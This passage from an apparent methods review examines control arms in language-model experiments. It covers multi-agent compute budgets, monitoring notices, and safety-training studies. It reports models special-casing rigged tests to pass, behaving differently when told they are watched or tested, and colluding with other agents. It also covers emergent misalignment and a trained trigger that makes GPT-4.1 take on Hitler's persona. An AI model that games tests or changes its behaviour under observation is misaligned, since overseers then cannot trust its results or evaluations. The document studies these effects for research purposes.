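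The "equal inference cost" in the title applies only to the search for prompts. In the final test, the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent made 18.0. The team scored 1.5 points higher with 1.8 times as many calls, which neither supports nor refutes a gain from coordination. The two systems disagreed on only 16 tasks, and the team won nine of them. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to +7 points.

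The records of what each role did are better evidence that the team's structure had no effect. The planner and critic prompts were both empty after the search, and Dylan and colleagues report that the critic never changed the executor's decision. But the equal-call rule may have contributed by leaving too few calls to develop those prompts. On 80 WebShop shopping tasks, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, a difference that was not significant.

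### Divided evidence and parallel work

In most of these experiments, every agent receives the same question and information. Messages between the agents can't add evidence about the answer, because they derive from text every agent already has. They can still help a model that uses that text poorly, just as further thinking can. The case for several agents is stronger if each has evidence the others lack.

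Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with 200 artificial problems in which five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. All five could see four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. Another six criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of those six.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, one answer from each agent | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote, six answers from each agent | 1.0% | 23,002 |
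| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from other problems | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

A control can use the same computation as the treatment and still be a poor one. Debate beat a vote with almost the same number of tokens by 17 points, but the vote was a weak comparison. Each agent's own evidence points to the wrong candidate, so more votes make the majority more reliably wrong. Random guessing would score 25%, so neither system did well, though the 17-point gap alone could be mistaken for a large benefit from coordination.

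The agents also mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of problems. When an agent and its four peers all favoured the wrong candidate, the agent switched 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time in the placebo, where the messages were irrelevant. This difference probably explains why the placebo did better.

The last row is the best control if someone can put all the evidence in one prompt. If the documents are too long for that, or the law bars agents from sharing them, no such control exists. A small model's failure on an artificial problem is weak evidence about how current models would do in those cases.

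*Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence in favour of teams. Using several agents helped on tasks with parts that could be done in parallel. According to Tran and Kiela, the benefits at equal computation were concentrated in weaker models and harder settings, and shrank or reversed as the underlying model improved. The nine-study audit largely omits the favourable cases. It uses 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues' paper, all from two sets of programming and command-line tasks, because only those reported scores in the necessary form.

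In another study in the audit, by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), debate scored 0.700, a mixture of agents 0.714, and a vote over ten samples 0.687. The amounts of computation were comparable but not equal, because the figures come from plots of accuracy against cost. A small gain over voting is therefore possible but not established.

Teams may also cope better with corrupted reasoning. Tran and Kiela replaced parts of Qwen3's reasoning with random tokens before it answered. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens, but the sequential team did better at 70%. When they inserted irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. Few real tasks damage a model's reasoning as badly as replacing 70% of its tokens.

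Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, offer a theory of when splitting a budget should pay. Suppose one agent's advantage over guessing grows as x^β with its computation x, and that organising N agents multiplies the advantage by N^s. If the agents share a budget B equally, the group's advantage is proportional to:

N^s (B/N)^β = B^β N^(s−β)

This grows with N only if s is greater than β. Splitting the budget therefore helps when a single agent would gain little from further thinking and the group combines its answers well. Shared errors among agents and information lost in messages both lower s. A single reader can also take in only a limited number of messages, so a large group needs intermediate layers, each of which can lose more information.

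Liu and colleagues tested the theory's predictions in simulations that share its assumptions, and its formula applies only when agents do slightly better than chance. Their groups also include agents that only vote, which *PACE* would class as a control. If a group beat one agent that thinks for a long time in this theory, that would therefore not necessarily show that discussion helps.

### Which resource to equalise

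The debate with five agents, two rounds and 500-token texts used 15,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output. How many samples its control should get depends on the resource:

| Resource held equal | Samples for the control |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | 5 |
| Model calls | 10 |
| Generated tokens | 10 |
| Money, if output costs five times as much as input | 13 |
| All tokens | 20 |

No number of samples matches the debate on every measure. Ten samples match its number of calls and output tokens but use only a third as many input tokens. Twenty match its total tokens but generate twice as much text and, at these prices, cost 50% more. If the provider charges less for a prompt it has already processed, the money spent on the debate buys more than 13 samples.

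Time is even harder to fit into the table. Samples can all run at once, while the second round of a debate has to wait for the first. With enough hardware, twenty parallel samples could finish in about half the time of a two-round debate. On a long research task, however, several agents can be faster than one because they can read different documents at the same time, while a single agent has to read them in turn. A user who needs the result within an hour may reasonably pay for the extra tokens. For that user, the fair comparison is with the best single agent that can finish within the hour, rather than one given the same number of tokens.

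Total tokens seem the most useful default for testing whether communication itself helps, because they include the messages that agents have to read. Money is a better measure for a developer comparing products, although a result in dollars can go out of date when prices change, even if the systems stay the same. Calls are easy to count, but a ten-token reply counts the same as a ten-thousand-token one. Limits on thinking tokens leave out the tokens in the messages agents read, and they depend on a count that the provider may not report accurately. Researchers should choose a control before they see the scores, since they could otherwise pick whichever of the five in the table gives the most favourable result.

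The control should also have the same tools as the treatment. If a team of agents can run a program's tests and pick a version that passes, the control should be best-of-n with the same tests. If it were a majority vote without them, gains from the tests would look like gains from cooperation. Some treatments are supposed to work through extra computation, and equalising it would remove the effect under study.

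Researchers can serve readers with different budgets with little extra work by drawing the largest number of samples once and using those same samples to calculate the vote's accuracy for every smaller number. If they also report the calls, tokens, money and time for each number, readers can find the control that matches their own constraint.

The budget for developing a team is harder to report, because it includes designs that never appear in the paper. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated researchers choosing the best of 20 designs on 100 practice tasks, when no design was truly better than the control. Ignoring the search led to a false claim of improvement in 24.6% of simulations, compared with 2.0% when a separate set of tasks was used to test for improvement. Counting the search, total computation was 5.8 times the amount used in the final test.

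## Monitoring and measurement as treatments of their own

Researchers usually record what an agent does, and many add a monitor, which is a program or second model that checks the agent's work for mistakes or misconduct. A monitor can change the behaviour it measures. If it runs only in the control arm, that arm receives an extra treatment. If it runs in both arms, it can still change the size of the effect under study.

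| Monitoring | What it can change | When it is inert |
|---|---|---|
| A log the model cannot detect | Nothing the model receives | Always, if the rest of the run stays the same |
| A notice of observation | The prompt | When the wording does not affect the outcome, which only a test can show |
| A verdict that stops or repeats runs | Which runs count | When it never triggers |
| A verdict in the training reward | The weights | When all attempts at a problem get the same verdict |

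### From a silent log to a training reward

A model's answers depend on its weights, its input and random sampling. A log on a separate machine changes none of these, so every answer has the same probability with or without the log. In trials with people, measurement rarely leaves behavior unaffected, because participants usually know about it.

A silent log can still affect the outcome. It may slow each command enough that the agent runs out of time. The team may also read the treated agent's logs, notice a broken tool and repair it in that arm only. French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, warn of the same problem in medicine, where extra measurements can lead doctors to change a patient's care.

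A monitor that repeats runs directly affects the score. Suppose a control agent solves half of its tasks, and a monitor flags 60% of the failed runs and 10% of the successful ones. The agent gets one fresh attempt at each flagged task. After the first attempts, 45% of tasks are solved and unflagged. Another 35% get a second attempt, and half of those succeed, so the score rises to 62.5%. If only the control arm had this monitor, a planning module that raises success from 50% to 60% would look harmful.

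Repeating a random 35% of the runs would leave the score at 50%, so the whole gain comes from the information in the monitor's verdicts, as it does when a checker picks the best of several samples. Stopping flagged runs instead of repeating them would lower the score to 45% if the team counted stopped runs as failures, or raise it to 69% if the team excluded them.

If a monitor's verdict is part of the training reward, its effects on the model remain after the team switches the monitor off. When four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, subtracting the average gives each success a weight of +0.5 and each failure a weight of −0.5. If the monitor wrongly flags the first success and cancels its reward, the weights become −0.25, +0.75, −0.25 and −0.25, and training discourages a correct solution. Subtracting the same penalty from all four rewards would leave the weights unchanged, because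 the average would fall by the same amount.

Verdicts can affect an agent's performance even when they carry no information. In Wang's household game, small random rewards halved an agent's success rate. To test whether the content of the verdicts matters, a team therefore needs an arm with random penalties as frequent as the monitor's, as well as an arm without the monitor.

### Tests of monitoring notices

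A monitoring notice adds only a sentence or two to the prompt, and its effect is hard to predict. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether such a notice makes models more open about what influenced them. Mehta gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, then counted how often their written reasoning mentioned the hint. Across 11 models, the rate was 20.7% without a notice and 21.8% with one (p = 0.38, about 1,900 trials in each arm). A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 3.8 percentage points, so a large average effect is unlikely.

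However, the treatment combined the notice with a request that the model describe its reasoning accurately. The measurement was also crude, because a program searched the responses for words such as "notice" and "observe", which also occur in ordinary reasoning, and nobody checked the results by hand.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, found clearer effects on refusals. They gave four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Each request came with one of five cues. The baseline cue was a sentence describing the model as a helpful assistant, and the other four added a note to it:

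| Added note | Change in refusal of harmful requests (points) | Change for harmless requests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logging for service quality | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Logging and review by a safety team | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A machine-style tag marking a safety test | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A plain statement that this is a scored safety test | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The effect of plain logging is doubtful. On a subset of responses, it was 2.9 points using the main judge model's scores but 0.7 (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 3.6) using a second judge's. The gap between the two logging notes is more reliable. It was 4.6 points on the full data, had the same sign in all 24 combinations of model and language, and also appeared in the second judge's scores.

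Garg and colleagues interpret this gap as the effect of evaluation, separate from that of monitoring. But the notes also differ in the stated purpose of the log, since the safety team checks "compliance with usage policies". Some of the 4.6 points may come from a reminder that there are rules. The plain statement includes an explicit warning that unsafe responses count as failures, so it reveals the correct answer as well as the test.

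An experiment on cheating suggests that such reminders can be powerful. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks in which one test demanded a wrong result. No correct program could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Ghosh added different sentences to the prompt and ran the same 60 tasks each time:

| Added sentence | Cheats |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
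| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

The most effective sentence mentions no observer, and it beat the AI-reviewer notice in a direct comparison (p = 0.016). The sentences about observers may therefore work partly by reminding the model of a rule it could already infer, though Ghosh points out that the data can't distinguish this from an expectation of getting caught. The overall effect of a notice is well supported for this model. When Ghosh reran the "recorded" prompt alongside a new baseline, the counts were 6 with the prompt and 24 for the baseline.

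### Outcome, wording and model

These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different behaviour. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and not to rig tests, so even a vague notice of monitoring implies what the observer wants. It is less obvious that the observer wants models to mention a hint. When Mehta explicitly told models to look for hints and report them, they did so in every trial of the main experiment. They also reported hints in 68% of trials that contained none, so the instruction did more than make them open about hints they had seen.

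Wording made less difference in Mehta's other test, which ran 220 trials with each of five monitoring notices. The rate was 33.2% with the notice that the reasoning was monitored and logged, and 39.5% with a combination of several warnings and incentives, a gap that could be due to chance.

The starting level also limits how much a notice can change behavior. Gemma-3-27B refused 91.5% of harmful requests in Telugu with no added note, and telling it that it was being tested added only 2.5 points. In English, the same statement raised refusals by 16.0 points, from 71.9%. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 cheated on only 2 of Ghosh's 60 tasks without a notice, so the AI-reviewer notice could prevent at most two cheats, and it prevented one.

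Averages can also hide differences between models. In Mehta's main experiment, the notice raised Claude Opus 4's rate from 7.0% to 15.0% and GLM-4.7's from 3.3% to 9.6%, while the rates for Grok 4 and Kimi K2 fell by 3 to 4 points. Each arm had about 200 trials or fewer, so the falls could easily be due to chance, but at least one of the rises probably isn't.

Monitoring notices can also have opposite effects on different tasks. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* found that they generally reduced collusion between agents, but only slightly. In one case, where the prompt implicitly encouraged an agent to collude, a notice that its thoughts would be monitored significantly increased collusion.

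Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, changed test awareness without any notice. They located a pattern in each model's internal activations that accompanied remarks about being tested, then edited the weights to strengthen or weaken it. The models then received 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from a real university. The figures are the percentages of tasks that each model carried out:

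| Model | Unedited | Weakened test awareness | Strengthened test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

For two of the models, stronger test awareness increased harmful behaviour, the opposite of what Garg and colleagues found with an explicit notice. One explanation is that a test can imply either that someone is grading the answer or that the task is a simulation in which nothing can go wrong. The explicit notice rules out the second interpretation by stating that unsafe answers count as failures, but the edited models got no such information.

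The evidence from Qwen3 is harder to interpret. The model carried out more harmful tasks after edits to strengthen its awareness and after edits to weaken it, though the rise with stronger awareness was small. The weakening edits could be up to five times as large as the strengthening ones, so damage to the weights might explain some of the change. An equally large edit in an unrelated direction would be a suitable placebo.

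### Telling the control arm that nobody is watching

An assurance of privacy can change an agent's behavior, just as a monitoring notice can, so a comparison between the two combines both effects. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests with no mention of observers, 85% with a monitoring notice and 72% with an assurance of privacy. The refusal rates under the two notices differ by 13 points, but the monitoring notice accounts for only 5 of those points and the assurance of privacy for the other 8.

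Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, gave every arm a notice. In each session, four copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI is conscious. The outcome was the change in lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, between the first and last rounds. There were about 20 sessions per arm:

| Notice | Average rise in lexical diversity |
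|---|---|
| University researchers are evaluating the session | 24.9% |
| The session is under evaluation, by an unnamed observer | 24.2% |
| An automated AI system is evaluating the session | 22.2% |
| Nobody is observing the session | 20.6% |
| University researchers are the audience but are not monitoring | 17.7% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 4.3-point gap between evaluation by researchers and no observation was not significant, nor was the 2.7-point gap between researchers and the AI system. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo therefore lack good evidence for their conclusion that human observers have a stronger effect than automated ones. They also report a replication whose averages match the original run almost exactly in three of four arms. This adds little reassurance, because with this much variation between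 sessions, independent runs would usually differ by a point or two.

Even if the 4.3-point gap is real, the experiment can't show whether the monitoring notice raised lexical diversity or the assurance of privacy lowered it. The assurance helps control for vocabulary, because it uses the same words about observation and evaluation with the opposite meaning. But it is false, since the researchers recorded every session. A model that has learned to recognise experiments might also treat such an emphatic denial as a sign of one.

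There is little direct evidence on how such denials affect behaviour. In one arm of Ghosh's study, the prompt told Sonnet that the session was recorded but that a second command tool was private. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when the prompt mentioned only the recording. The false claim of privacy produced no visible increase in cheating, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one, and the prompt still described the rest of the session as recorded.

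Leaving out any mention of observers is the better control for most questions because it matches how many deployed models run, though models may still suspect a test. In Abdelnabi and Salem's study, the unedited models raised that possibility in 7% to 23% of their responses to harmful requests. Because the control arm already includes some suspicion, comparing it with a notified arm understates the effect of moving from no suspicion to certainty. Researchers who want to study the effect of telling models they are unobserved can add that assurance as another treatment arm, with an irrelevant notice of the same length as its placebo.

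### A pedometer for both arms

Medical researchers call changes caused by measurement "measurement reactivity". French and colleagues' clearest example is the pedometer. People walk more when they can see their step count, so programmes to increase exercise often include a pedometer. If a trial of such a programme also uses pedometers to measure the outcome, the control group gets part of the treatment.

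Suppose people walk 6,000 steps a day without a pedometer, 7,000 with one and 8,000 with the full programme, which includes one. The programme adds 2,000 steps, but a trial that gives the control group identical pedometers measures a gain of only 1,000. This bias towards zero occurs even though the trial follows the usual rule of measuring both arms in the same way. French and colleagues recommend that rule, but add that it is usually best to measure as little as possible, and that measurement should not overlap with the treatment.

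Coding agents offer a close parallel. Suppose a team builds a repair module that runs a program's unit tests, small checks of whether the code gives the right results, and shows the failures to the agent so that it can fix them. The team scores both arms with a checker that runs the same tests after every submission. If the checker also prints its results where the agent can read them, the control agent gets much of what the module provides. With invented success rates:

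| | Checker hides its results | Checker shows its results |
|---|---|---|
| No repair module | 42% | 58% |
| Repair module | 61% | 65% |
| Effect of the module | 19 points | 7 points |

The checker is applied equally to both arms, but it still reduces the difference between them from 19 points to 7. An intervention shared by both arms cancels out of the comparison only when its effect and the treatment's effect are additive, and here the two effects overlap.

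The bias can also go the other way. A module that saves lessons from failed tests would have nothing to save if the checker hid its results, so it would appear useful only when those results were visible. French and colleagues recognize this possibility in medicine, where a questionnaire may make people more receptive to a treatment by prompting them to think about their habits.

The table of success rates is laid out as a Solomon four-group design, in which researchers randomise participants to treatment or control and, separately, to a baseline measurement or none. French and colleagues reserve the design for trials where reactivity is a serious concern, because measurement effects are often small and it needs more participants. Researchers testing agents have less reason to expect small effects, since the treatment can consist mostly of test results, and they can run all four versions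 on the same tasks.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by scoring a copy of the agent's files after the run ends. Ghosh's experiments used both kinds of checking. The agent had three submissions and saw the results of the visible tests, while separate hidden tests ran on a copy of its work after it had stopped. Because the visible tests could still affect the agent, a repair module tested in that setup might show only the smaller gain.

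Questions to the agent need the same care. If a team studies how a treatment works by asking only the treated agent to explain its plan after each step, it also gives that agent extra reasoning. Ghosh and Mehta both asked their questions after the task, when the answers could no longer change the result.

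## Control models in experiments on safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, tell the truth and otherwise behave as its developer intends. Researchers who test a new safety method usually start from a chat model, a model already trained to hold conversations. Nearly every chat model has already had safety training too, which contaminates the control arm.

Starting from an earlier version of the model doesn't fully solve this. After pretraining alone, a model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so it can fail a safety test for reasons unrelated to safety. Researchers first have to teach it to converse, and the helpful replies they use as examples are usually harmless too. In one experiment described below, a 120-billion-parameter model was trained on 200,000 ordinary conversations and some documents about AI behaviour, but had no safety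 training as such. It gave risky advice in 0% of tests and misbehaved in 2% of other tests.

If the control model almost never misbehaves, researchers can't show much improvement from a safety method. Many therefore deliberately make a model misbehave, then test whether their method prevents or corrects the misbehavior. The control in these studies has often had safety training, followed by training that partly undoes it. Changing the system prompt used in the test also changes the control's score, sometimes by more than the difference the safety method makes.

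### Harm that spreads, and a prompt to contain it

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, such as by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This spread from narrow harmful training to other behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep bad behaviour learned in harmful training from spreading beyond that training. During the training, researchers use a system prompt to request the behaviour, for example by describing the model as an assistant that gives dangerous advice. The bad answers then follow from the instructions, so training is less likely to change how the model behaves in general. Researchers remove the prompt before testing the model.

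The inoculated model is trained with one prompt and tested with another. It may have learned to misbehave whenever a prompt resembles the training prompt, regardless of what the training prompt means. To rule this out, a study needs a control model trained with an equally unusual prompt.

### A control with the same prompt

The preprint *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) included such a control. Its treatment begins before the model has learned to converse. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode and behave well everywhere else. A token new to the model stands for this mode. The researchers mixed these documents with another 300 million tokens of ordinary pretraining text.

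The model was then trained on its 200,000 conversations, followed by about 18,000 examples of risky medical, financial and sports advice. During this harmful training, the system prompt stated that the model was in quarantine mode. The tests used a plain prompt without the token. They measured risky advice on new questions and misalignment on six other tests, such as questions about the model's goals.

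The table gives each arm's reduction in misalignment, in percentage points, compared with a model that had no quarantine documents and no system prompt during the harmful training:

| Arm | Quarantine documents | System prompt during harmful training | Risky advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-prompt control | None | Quarantine mode, spelled in ordinary tokens | No reduction | No reduction |
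| Harmless topics (average) | Baking, the Golden Gate Bridge, or no change in behaviour | Quarantine mode, new token | 9.33 | 13.33 |
| Unsafe topics (average) | Risky advice, rogue AI, misuse, or all three | Quarantine mode, new token | 31.5 | 20.25 |
| Inoculation prompting | None | Description of a harmful adviser | Larger than for unsafe topics | Similar to unsafe topics |

The same-prompt control rules out the possibility that any unfamiliar prompt during training is enough to contain the harm, since this control would then have improved too. The model trained on all three unsafe topics gave risky advice 21% of the time and was misaligned in 17% of the other tests, compared with 49% and 41% for what seems to be the same-prompt control.

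Unlike the treated models, this control lacks both the documents and the new token. The new token might have had some effect even without the documents. O'Brien and colleagues think this unlikely because earlier work found that irrelevant prompts don't inoculate, but they have no arm that tests it. The control also seems to have skipped the 600 million tokens of midtraining, so extra training on any text is another possible explanation.

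The harmless-topic arms address much of that. These models also read documents about a quarantine mode, but one in which the AI, for example, related every question to baking. If all the reductions use the same baseline, they can be split in the same way as the effects of placebo training. Documents on harmless topics account for 9.3 points of the 31.5-point reduction in risky advice, and the unsafe content adds 22.2. On the other tests, harmless topics account for 13.3 points of the 20.25-point reduction, and the unsafe content adds only 6.9. Documents that never described the behaviour to be contained therefore produced most of the reduction on the other tests.

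One of the three harmless topics may be a poor control. The "no change" documents show AI systems behaving well in situations where misbehaviour would be plausible, whether or not they are in quarantine mode, so training on them may directly teach good behaviour. The baking documents are less likely to do this, and the model trained on them still had a misalignment rate of only 22%, apparently on the broader tests.

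The placebo effect also depends on the setup. When O'Brien and colleagues replaced the harmful examples with reinforcement learning that rewarded dangerous advice, the harmless topics no longer gave reliable protection. On a 550-billion-parameter model, the harmless topics worked about as well as the unsafe ones.

Plain inoculation prompting is a different kind of control that tests whether the extra stage is worth having. It reduced risky advice by more than the extra stage did, and it needs only a sentence or two in the system prompt instead of hundreds of millions of tokens. A partial exception was reinforcement learning that rewarded only dangerous advice, where the model trained on all three unsafe topics stayed well behaved in every run and inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the reward also covered following instructions, inoculation prompting again did better.

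The 31.5 points probably also overstate the method's effect somewhat. O'Brien and colleagues tuned the amount and type of documents on the 120-billion-parameter model, and the same recipe was not consistently effective on a 30-billion-parameter one. A new model trained on a fresh, equally large set of documents scored 26% and 19%, slightly worse than the original model's 21% and 17%. With six times as many documents, the rates rose to 38% and 26%.

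### The test prompt can reverse the result

All of these reductions come from tests with a plain system prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested inoculated models under many prompts and found that the choice of prompt could determine whether inoculation helped or did harm.

One of their experiments used 90 questions with answers that fit the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions ask for the answer in an unusual format. GPT-4.1 trained on this data behaves normally until a question asks for that format, and then often takes on Hitler's character. The inoculated models had the same training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The researchers then asked each model for its name, in the special format, and counted how often it said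 Hitler:

| System prompt during the test | Without inoculation | With inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten runs |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | From 0% to 90%, depending on the run |

Inoculation removes most of the problem when the model is tested with no system prompt, but it creates a problem that the control doesn't have when the model is tested with the inoculation prompt. In the notation used for the memory module, the effect is Y(1,c) − Y(0,c), and its sign depends on the test prompt c. When c is the instruction to be funny, the sign can also depend on the random seed.

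The results in the first row are probably slightly too favorable to the inoculated models, because Dubiński and colleagues left one of the ten runs out of their further analysis after inoculation failed to suppress the character in it. A developer who trains only one model can't know beforehand whether inoculation will fail in that model.

A broader test, with eight open questions on unrelated subjects, gave smaller differences. With no system prompt, the models without inoculation gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. Inoculation with the prompt about an unexpected character lowered this to 6%. A different inoculation prompt, asking for the kind of answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given, lowered it to 2%. But under some test prompts, the models inoculated with this second prompt gave misaligned answers 13% of the time.

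The rates of 13% and 11% do not show that inoculation made these models worse, because the control's 11% comes from a test without a system prompt. Under the prompts used in the other inoculation experiment, the control's rate ranged from 3% to 19%, so it may have been above or below 13% under the prompts that produced the 13%. The question about the model's name is much better evidence of a reversal, because both kinds of model answered it under the same prompts.

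A developer can keep the exact inoculation prompt out of a finished product, but other prompts can have a similar effect. O'Brien and colleagues tested their inoculated model with ordinary words in place of the new token. When the prompt said that the model was in "quarantine mode", it gave risky advice 51% of the time, compared with 21% under the plain prompt. "Sandbox" gave 38% and "simulation" 43%. The "quarantine mode" rate is about the same as the control's rate under a plain prompt, but measuring how much protection was left would require the control's rate with the same words.

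### When a control only looks inert

The test prompt can also change which arms count as controls. To test whether insecure code itself caused broad misalignment, Betley and colleagues trained one model on secure code and another on the same insecure code, given in reply to requests that explained why the user wanted it, such as to teach a class. Neither model became broadly misaligned. The second result seemed to show that training on insecure code is harmless when the user has a good reason to ask for it.

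Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and added a test that attached a note about preparing class materials to each question. With the note, the models trained on insecure code for teaching gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, averaged over seven runs. The models trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the note. The teaching arm was therefore a null control only under the original test prompt. For GPT-4o, the rate with the note was 0.3%, so a team that used only that model would probably have missed the problem.

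A missing control limits another of their findings. They inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and found that harmless test prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" could bring out misaligned answers. The same test prompts didn't have this effect on untrained GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code, so neither the prompts alone nor training on code in general explains it. But both controls lack the insecure code as well as the inoculation. A model trained on insecure code without inoculation might be affected by the test prompts just as strongly, or more so.

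The system prompts that software adds by default can also affect results. The default prompt for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct includes a sentence telling the model that it is Qwen. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues removed this sentence during training on three harmful datasets in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Misalignment fell for all three, and by more than half for risky financial advice.

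Tagade and colleagues infer that emergent misalignment depends on the model having a clear identity for the training to disrupt. A simpler explanation is possible if the software still added the prompt during testing. The model would then have been trained without the prompt and tested with it, the same kind of mismatch that may explain part of inoculation. Running all four combinations of training and testing with and without the prompt would separate the two explanations.

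### Safety content or any further training

A test of an extra stage of safety training also needs a control, such as a model given the same amount of ordinary training. Tagade and colleagues made this comparison for a method that teaches a model to recognise its own writing by picking which of two summaries of a news article it wrote. They first trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, which raised its average misalignment over four tests from 3% to 49%. They then trained the misaligned model on 2,000 examples of either self-recognition, correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions. All four kinds of training brought the average down to between 5% and 8%.

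Without the other three arms, the recovery would have looked like evidence that a model needs self-knowledge to behave well. General knowledge questions, which have no obvious safety content, worked about as well.

Further training doesn't always repair the damage. On Qwen, practice in counting words helped after two kinds of harmful training but had no effect after training on bad medical advice. Tagade and colleagues note that bad medical advice was also the only one of the three that had not made the model worse at counting words. They suggest that training repairs a model when it restores an ability that the harmful training damaged. This is only a plausible guess, because there were just three datasets and, in one case, the model recovered substantially even though the ability had barely suffered.

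Self-recognition training with randomly assigned labels would have been a harmful control, because it increased misalignment in Qwen and in Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model.

The order of training also matters. When the extra stage came before the harmful training, all four kinds lowered GPT-4.1's average misalignment, but only self-recognition lowered it on every test. On Qwen, training first on correct financial and medical advice made the later effects of risky financial advice worse than they were with no extra stage. Self-recognition did no substantial harm in any combination of model and dataset. This is some evidence that its content matters for prevention, although on Seed-OSS, correct medical advice protected better against risky financial advice.

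In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) used added data to study how an inoculation prompt can bring back misalignment after training. They trained three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on dangerous sports advice, using an inoculation prompt. The models were almost never misaligned without the prompt, but gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when it was added back.

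To close this gap, the researchers collected 200 answers that each model gave without a system prompt. They then put the inoculation prompt in front of the same questions and trained each model to give the same answers. Misalignment when the prompt was present fell by 96% to 100%. A control trained on 200 ordinary instructions improved only partly, so the amount of extra training can't explain the whole result.

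However, the two arms differ in more than safety content, because every treatment example included the inoculation prompt and the ordinary instructions didn't. The models may have needed only practice at answering normally under that prompt, in which case ordinary instructions with the prompt attached would work too. An arm trained on those examples would be a stricter control and would require no more resources than the one used.

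Gautam and colleagues also trained models with a neutral prompt that named the topic of sports advice but didn't describe any harm. These models showed a similar gap between tests with and without their training prompt. The paper concludes that the protection comes from the description of harm, but the similar gap is evidence against this. Results on a wider set of 17 test prompts support the conclusion better, because there the neutral-prompt models behaved about as badly as models trained with no prompt. That result agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' same-prompt control, which also had no protection, but it is hard to reconcile with the similar gap.

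### A developer's before-and-after comparison

Developers can compare a model before and after safety training because they have access to their own models at every stage. Anthropic researchers made this comparison in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), using models that had learned reward hacking (getting a high reward by cheating on the task) and had become more broadly misaligned. They then safety-trained these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, on prompts that resembled ordinary chats.

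Dubiński and colleagues report that after safety training, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. A team that ran only the chat tests would have reported that the training removed the misalignment completely. The control was the same model after it had learned to cheat but before safety training. The comparison therefore measures how well safety training repairs a model that has learned to cheat, but it can't show how much the training would add to a model that had never learned to.

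The same report found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in relative terms when models were tested without the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation may leave fewer hidden problems in Anthropic's setup than in theirs because Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. In a small test of whether learning from a model's own attempts matters, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When tested with that prompt, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if trained on its own false answers and 21.6% if trained on another model's.

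## Choosing between a null, usual practice and the strongest alternative

A treatment can look good against one control and useless against another, even when both comparisons are sound, because each control tests something different. Comparison with a null shows whether the treatment does anything, comparison with usual practice shows whether it improves on what people do now, and comparison with the strongest alternative shows whether it beats the best other use of the same effort.

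One scaffold can get a different answer each time. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, tested a scaffold for negotiation that tracks what the other side seems to want and plans each round. In one exercise, two copies of a model negotiate a job offer. The score is the joint gain from the deal, as a share of the largest gain possible. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.903 with the scaffold, which can be set against three other scores in the paper:

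| Control | Score | Lead of Opus with the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Opus without the scaffold | 0.800 | +0.103 |
| Pairs of business students on a negotiation course | 0.874 | +0.029 |
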